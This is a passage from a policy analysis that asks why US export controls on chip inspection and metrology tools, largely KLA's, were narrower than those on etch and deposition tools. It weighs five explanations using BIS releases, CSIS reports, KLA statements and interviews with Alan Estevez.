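Five explanations are plausible, and more than one may be true. Each would have shaped the rules differently if it had been the main cause.

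| Possible main cause | What the rules should then look like |
|---|---|
| Officials judged the tools generic | Strict controls on any type of tool that serves only advanced chips, lighter ones on the rest |
| They relied on the end-use control | Few inspection tools listed until officials lost confidence in that control |
| They wrote lists around structures unique to advanced chips | Strict controls wherever a tool has a close link to such a structure |
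| They waited for allies or bargained with them | Listings timed to allied decisions, and early action on tools that American companies dominate |
| Toolmakers' interests weighed on them | The lightest treatment for the tools with the most sales to lose |

Most of the evidence comes from the reasons BIS published with its rules and from a few accounts by officials. BIS wrote those reasons partly to defend the rules.

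### What officials said they wanted

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it meant the controls to be narrow. In 2023 it wrote that its first package had interfered with trade "no more than necessary" and described its method as "a scalpel approach". In *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), the BIS press release for the December 2024 package, officials called the strategy "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a small set of technologies. Thea Rozman Kendler, the assistant secretary who oversaw the export rules, said in the same release that the rules should constrain China's production of the most advanced technologies without "unduly interfering" with trade.

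These statements are good evidence that officials wanted narrow controls in general. They do little to explain the narrower controls on inspection tools, because officials had the same aim for deposition tools, which BIS listed first and restricted most heavily.

### Officials judged the tools generic

BIS said it put tools in the lower tier because they also have legitimate uses in mature-node factories. The December 2024 lists fit that explanation well, since BIS applied it to tools of every type. It moved generic etch and deposition tools down from 3B001, and it kept the countrywide control on EUV mask inspection, which no mature-node factory needs. Officials would have had no reason to do either if they had simply wanted to protect process control tools.

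The reasoning predates the December 2024 rule. Gregory Allen wrote in CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* that, starting with the first package, officials used countrywide controls for tools that were useful only for advanced chips, and controls on end uses and buyers for the much larger set of tools that served both old and new generations.

This explanation fits BIS's mistakes less well. None of the seven tools it had to move down from the strict list were for wafer inspection or metrology. If officials had applied the same test to every type of tool and sometimes misjudged the result, they might have put some inspection tools on that list too. With only seven tools, this could be chance. Or officials may not yet have looked closely at inspection tools, or may have found them easier to recognise as generic.

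The judgement also does not explain why BIS wrote a separate, stricter paragraph for some etch and deposition tools but not for the most sensitive inspection tools. BIS has published a reason only for the lower tier as a whole.

### Lists written around chip structures

A related explanation is that officials found it easier to write strict controls for tools that make a recognisable structure. For example, one of the December 2024 additions to 3B001 covers tools that etch holes for through-silicon vias, where the holes are at least ten times as deep as they are wide. The Bureau of Industry and Security believed this ratio described the vias in advanced packaging but not those in older processes. The control on EUV mask inspection is similar, because an EUV mask indicates the generation of chip. Drafters had no comparable object to specify for ordinary wafer inspection tools.

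But the same etch entry also sets performance thresholds. It covers tools that etch faster than 7 micrometres a minute with less than 2 per cent variation, because BIS considered speed and uniformity important for volume production. A neighbouring entry covers tools that remove silicon from the back of a wafer to expose the vias, if they can detect when to stop and correct for differences in the wafer's thickness. BIS was therefore willing to write performance, and even a built-in ability to measure, into a countrywide control. It could have controlled inspection tools in the same way, by setting a threshold for the defect size they can detect.

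A focus on advanced structures doesn't explain two other choices well. The first package listed no etch tools, although the silicon-germanium etch tool has as clear a link to advanced transistors as any deposition tool. BIS also put optical tools with software for non-planar transistors into 3B994, although these have the closest link to an advanced structure of any wafer metrology tool on the lists. Their placement makes more sense if BIS was asking whether a mature-node factory could also use them. The focus on structures probably shaped the wording of the lists more than the assignment of tools to tiers.

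### Officials relied on the end-use control

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the first list of tools and the end-use control together, so from the start officials could restrict advanced-node factories' purchases of inspection tools without listing those tools.

At first the end-use control seemed likely to be quite effective. KLA's *Letter to Shareholders* (2022), published less than three weeks after the first package, estimated that the new rules would directly reduce the company's 2023 revenue by $600 million to $900 million. That was about 23 to 34 per cent of its revenue from China in the previous fiscal year, even though the new list contained no inspection tools. An official who saw that estimate could reasonably have concluded that the rules already covered process control. KLA's sales in China then held up better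 than the estimate implied.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also defended this approach in public. A commenter on the first package warned that Chinese factories might resell a whole production line to a maker of military products, and asked for much stricter controls. BIS answered in 2023 that such transfers already needed authorisation and that toolmakers usually had staff on site. It added that Chinese import certificates, which some licences require, helped it identify diversion. BIS was expressing confidence in the existing rules for equipment in general, and may not have had inspection tools in mind.

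By late 2024 that confidence had weakened. CSIS described the end-use rules as the strictest part of the 2022 package but not necessarily the most effective. Industry sources said SMIC, Huawei and YMTC had used shell companies and partner firms to keep buying American equipment. Allen saw the new red flags and the 140 additions to the Entity List as signs of official frustration. He also thought the list would help the Dutch and Japanese governments, which have fewer staff to work out what a Chinese factory makes.

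This account explains the timing well. BIS left inspection tools off its lists while it trusted the end-use control, and added them once it had doubts. But the end-use control covered etch and deposition tools just as fully, so an official who trusted it completely would not have needed a countrywide list of deposition tools either.

If doubts about end-use controls were the main cause, it is also odd that BIS responded for inspection tools mostly by restricting sales to more named buyers. Alan Estevez, who headed BIS under President Biden, told CSIS that his administration had gone further than its predecessor by issuing countrywide controls instead of controls on specific entities. BIS did not issue countrywide controls for wafer inspection and metrology tools.

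### Waiting for allies and bargaining with them

In January 2022 the Semiconductor Industry Association (2022) sent BIS a guide to allied countries' export laws. The association said that most allies could restrict only products on multilateral lists, with rare exceptions. Changing the Wassenaar list required every member's consent, and Russia was a member. A European government could restrict an unlisted product on grounds of "public security", but none had yet used that power against a particular country over wider strategic concerns. The association described a middle course in which a few supplier countries would coordinate controls outside the multilateral lists. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands later did much the same.

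The legal obstacles gave BIS a reason to go slowly, but they also applied to etch and deposition tools. BIS also did not consistently wait for allies to act. It listed deposition tools in October 2022 without waiting for allied controls, and later argued that the security concerns were too urgent to wait for a multilateral agreement. It listed etch tools three months after Japan restricted some of its own etch tools, but listed patterned-wafer inspection and overlay tools four months before the Dutch licence requirement took effect.

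The evidence of bargaining is better for 2024. The day after the December package, The Asia Group, a consultancy, wrote in its memo *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) that the administration had signalled for months that it would use the foreign direct product rule to bring allies into line. The memo described an exchange in which Japan and the Netherlands received exemptions from the new rules on foreign-made tools, and the consultancy expected both to announce related controls of their own within weeks.

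BIS gave the exemption to 33 countries, including Japan and most EU members, but not to South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. Officials told CSIS that the exemption gave South Korea an incentive to join the existing arrangement with Japan and the Netherlands. Five days after the package, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said publicly that she had to make "damn sure" China could not buy the same things from Japan, Korea or Europe. Officials also said that the controls meant to hinder repeated patterning would work best once allies adopted them. That would apply to the controls on overlay tools, because ASML also makes those tools.

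Estevez described the talks with allied governments in a 2026 interview with The Wire China, *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*. He said those governments knew the United States could invoke the foreign direct product rule, and some would have preferred that to a negotiated agreement because they could then blame Washington for lost sales. He worried that pushing too hard would damage other parts of the relationship. On servicing, he accepted allied restrictions that were looser than the American rule, covering major repairs but not routine maintenance.

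So American negotiators compromised on scope in at least one area. But the interview does not mention inspection or metrology, and neither The Asia Group nor CSIS reports that Washington gave up a countrywide control on inspection tools in return for allied support. The Dutch licence requirement suggests there was no such trade, since it covers every Chinese buyer and the American one does not. European law may explain part of that difference. The association had told BIS that allied governments lacked flexible rules for particular buyers and end uses, so a licence requirement on the product itself was the easiest kind for the Dutch to write.

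KLA's near-monopoly is the hardest fact for the allied explanation to account for. If officials mainly feared that foreign companies would replace American ones, they should have controlled high-resolution optical inspection tools early, because Chinese factories had few alternatives. Instead, officials listed those tools on the same day and in the same tier as overlay tools, for which they needed Dutch help.

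Estevez said officials put every major control through a checklist. They asked:

- what the control should achieve, and whether it was likely to do so;
- whether they could enforce it;
- how it would affect industry;
- whether they needed allies;
- how China might retaliate.

A countrywide control on KLA's best optical tools would have been easier to enforce than a rule that depends on what a factory makes, and it would have needed relatively little allied help. So if officials considered such a control and rejected it, they more likely objected to its cost to industry or doubted how much it would slow Chinese AI. Estevez did not say whether they had considered one.

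### Toolmakers' interests

Officials acknowledged that they considered the cost to industry, as in Estevez's checklist. CSIS also listed limiting American companies' losses as one of the three strategic aims of the controls since 2022. The government pursued this aim by letting the companies keep selling less advanced technology to China. That officials considered these losses does not mean companies persuaded them to spare particular tools.

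In its October 2022 letter, KLA told shareholders that a "meaningful amount" of its Chinese business came from older chip generations, which were not the focus of the new rules. It also said it was "engaging collaboratively" with the government to provide product information. KLA described this as a way to work out how the rules would affect it, and did not mention asking for lighter ones. It expected to resell some of the affected tools to other customers, who were facing long waits, so its losses at that point would have been smaller than the headline estimate. KLA also told shareholders that process control plays a "critical enabling role" when customers move to new chip generations, which is close to what supporters of wider controls argue.

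The Semiconductor Industry Association has publicly asked for narrower controls, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed some rules in response to companies' comments. BIS received 43 relevant comments on its first package, and the resulting changes mostly helped companies that sold deposition tools or components. BIS had left wafer inspection tools off the strict list before it asked for comments, so the comments were not the reason for their absence.

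Companies may also have influenced the rules in private. Government sources told CSIS that the Commerce Department and BIS were significantly more receptive to exporters' concerns than other agencies. The State, Defense and Energy Departments took part in the debate over the December 2024 package, but BIS generally decides alone on companies' requests for advisory opinions, which are letters explaining how the rules apply to a particular case. Industry sources said these letters had greatly expanded legal sales of chipmaking equipment to China. BIS rarely publishes them, so outsiders cannot tell how many concerned inspection tools. The sources were unnamed, and some may have worked for agencies that wanted stricter rules.

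Commercial pressure does not easily explain why the controls on KLA's tools were narrower than those on Lam's, since Lam also depends heavily on China. A countrywide control might have cost KLA more than Lam because mature-node factories buy more of KLA's range. But this explanation is hard to distinguish from the argument that KLA's tools are generic. Tools used at every chip generation usually have more Chinese sales at risk, so both explanations predict nearly the same list of controlled tools.

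An inspection tool that was used only for advanced chips and sold well in China would help show whether commercial interests explain the narrower controls. If BIS had left such a tool in the lower tier, commercial interests would be the better explanation. EUV mask inspection is not a useful test because Chinese factories have no EUV scanners, so strictly controlling it cost toolmakers little.

The December 2024 rule is evidence against a strong version of the commercial explanation, since BIS issued it even though KLA stood to lose about half a billion dollars. In his interview with The Wire China, Estevez also gave little weight to the argument that lost Chinese revenue would weaken American research. Yet he defended naming companies one by one, instead of restricting all their affiliates, partly because some affiliates were harmless and losing their business could damage national security.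 He was defending his own record in both answers, but together they suggest that revenue mattered to him when he saw little security benefit in stopping a sale.

### What changed between 2022 and 2024

Doubts about the end-use control help explain why BIS tightened its rules in 2024, but not why it singled out overlay and inspection tools. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* suggests another cause: officials had underestimated China's ability to work around technical limits. This became clear in September 2023, when Huawei released its phone with SMIC's 7-nanometre chip. Officials who expected the lack of EUV scanners to stop SMIC would have had less reason to worry about the tools that make older scanners accurate.

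The new overlay control fits this account because the Bureau of Industry and Security justified it by citing the needs of repeated patterning. The October 2023 package came only weeks after the phone, which probably left too little time for major additions. CSIS observed that the United States updated these controls about once a year, so the next package was the first realistic opportunity to make them.

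The phone cannot have been a complete surprise, though. Allen noted that SMIC was already selling 7-nanometre chips by July 2022, before the first controls. Officials may have known about those chips and doubted that SMIC could make them in large numbers. Estevez had claimed, according to Allen, that the controls would shut down advanced production at SMIC and other Chinese logic chipmakers, but they did not.

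### Why the rules have stayed narrow since

The 2024 rules may have lasted under a different administration for reasons other than the ones that produced them. In The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), a former official who had served under both Biden and Trump said export controls "aren't in vogue" and expected the Trump administration to do little about them until it had finished most of its trade agenda. Two months later BIS suspended the affiliates rule. In 2026 Estevez said the president could relax some controls as part of a larger deal with China.

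In 2025 the administration tightened some equipment rules for specific buyers. A rule of 29 August required Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix to obtain individual licences to ship equipment to their Chinese subsidiaries, and the government applied a similar restriction to TSMC.
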